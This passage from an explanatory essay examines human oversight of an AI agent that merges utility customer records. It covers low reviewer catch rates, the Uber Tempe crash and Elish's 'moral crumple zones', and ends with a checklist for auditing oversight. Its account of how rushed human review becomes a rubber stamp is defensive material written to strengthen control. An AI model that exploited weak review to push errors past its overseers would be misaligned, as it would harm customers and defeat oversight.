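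The utility could easily end up in this position. It could truthfully tell its customers that a person approves every merger, and they would probably assume that this person catches most mistakes, even if the person caught only 40% of them. Managers who trust the approval rule might also let the agent propose riskier mergers than they would without the rule.

A weak check still has some value, since catching 40% of the wrong mergers protects about five sets of customers a day. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, rather than have the same systems run unwatched. The agency's case would then go to public review before it could adopt the algorithm. A private utility may have no public body to approve its plans, but it could still test its reviewers before the agent goes live and publish the results. If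 the catch rate were 40%, the utility would have to decide whether to make fewer mergers, give reviewers more time or leave doubtful duplicates alone.

### Who answers for a mistake

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. In her analogy, this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

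In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and lacking safeguards against complacency. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, although Uber had designed the job she neglected.

If the Hales' merger goes wrong, the utility's log will show which reviewer approved it and that the approval took 30 seconds. It won't list the manager who expected 720 decisions a day, the designer who left the dates of birth off the screen, or the director who doubled the agent's output. Investigators who start from the log will probably look no further than the reviewer, so the next reviewer will face the same screen and queue.

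Holding nobody responsible would be worse for the Hales. Someone has to explain what happened, pay compensation and change the process, and an AI agent can't do any of this in a way that would satisfy them. A person who expects to answer for the result also has a reason to stop the agent when something looks wrong. Elish's argument therefore supports holding people responsible for what they control. The manager who sets the agent's permissions, the queue and the time per item should answer for the number of errors that get through. A reviewer should answer for ignoring evidence on the screen only if there was enough time to read it.

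Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the person who oversees the agent have the expertise to judge its output and not benefit from approving it. They also recommend that employers drop productivity targets that discourage close checking. At the utility, a manager whose bonus depends on the number of duplicates removed should not decide how many mergers need human review.

### How an outsider could judge the utility

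A regulator, a journalist or a customers' group could ask the utility to:

1. Give the catch rate and the false-alarm rate for each kind of repair, with the number of seeded errors behind them. A percentage without a count means little.
2. Explain who chose the seeded errors, and show that they include mistakes that reviewers had missed.
3. State how many repairs the agent makes a day, how many a person reads, and how long that person has for each.
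4. Have a reviewer decide on a few mergers without seeing the agent's proposals, and separate two wrongly merged test accounts by hand.
5. Let a reviewer stop the agent on an ordinary working day, without asking a manager, and time how long it takes.
6. Show the date, duration and result of the last exercise in restoring records from a backup.
7. Describe what changed the last time the catch rate fell. Slowing the agent down is a better answer than sending everyone a reminder to be careful.
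8. Name the manager who answers for the errors that get through, and explain how a customer like Robert Hale can reach that person.
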